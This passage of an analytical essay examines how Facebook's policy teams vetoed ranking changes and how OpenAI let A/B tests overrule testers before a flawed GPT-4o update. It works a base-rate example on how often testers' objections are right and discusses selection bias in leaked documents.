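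Some vetoes had nothing to do with metrics or users. *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a leaked memo by a Facebook employee, says the company's communications and public policy teams gave input on algorithm design and often blocked changes that could harm powerful political actors. Roose and colleagues give an example, citing people with knowledge of the discussions. Staff had built software to demote "hate bait", posts that provoke floods of hateful comments, but the policy team limited it to groups because on pages it would mainly have affected right-wing publishers. Rosen disputed this, saying that applying it to pages could punish publishers for what their followers wrote and would let hostile users reduce a page's reach by flooding it with abuse.

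### How much three failures can show

The three cases show that a launch can go wrong despite a good A/B result and a satisfied sample of users. We can't tell from them how often testers or complaining users are right, because outsiders heard about these disputes only after something had gone wrong. Willison (2025), an independent software developer, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. He was surely right in this case, but whether companies should follow the vibe checks as a general rule depends on how often testers object to updates that turn out to be harmless.

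Suppose 5 of every 100 updates are harmful, and testers object to 4 of those 5 but also to 19 of the 95 harmless ones. Only 4 of their 23 objections, or 17%, would be correct. A manager who always overruled them would usually be right, and could argue persuasively that the testers were just nervous. Overruling them every time would still be a bad policy if a harmful launch did more than about five times as much damage as an unnecessary delay, which seems likely for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

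The leaked Facebook documents have a further bias, because a whistleblower worried about harm collected them and journalists then chose which to publish. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* released 37 files but left out two notes from an internal series on MSI because the notes contained sensitive information. Disputes in which the metrics turned out to be right would have interested fewer people, and may be in the same archives.

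OpenAI could fill part of this gap from its own records. It made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before the post-mortem, and expert staff tried out each one before launch. If it published what those testers said about every update, including the ones that caused no trouble, outsiders could begin to estimate how much weight to give testers' doubts.
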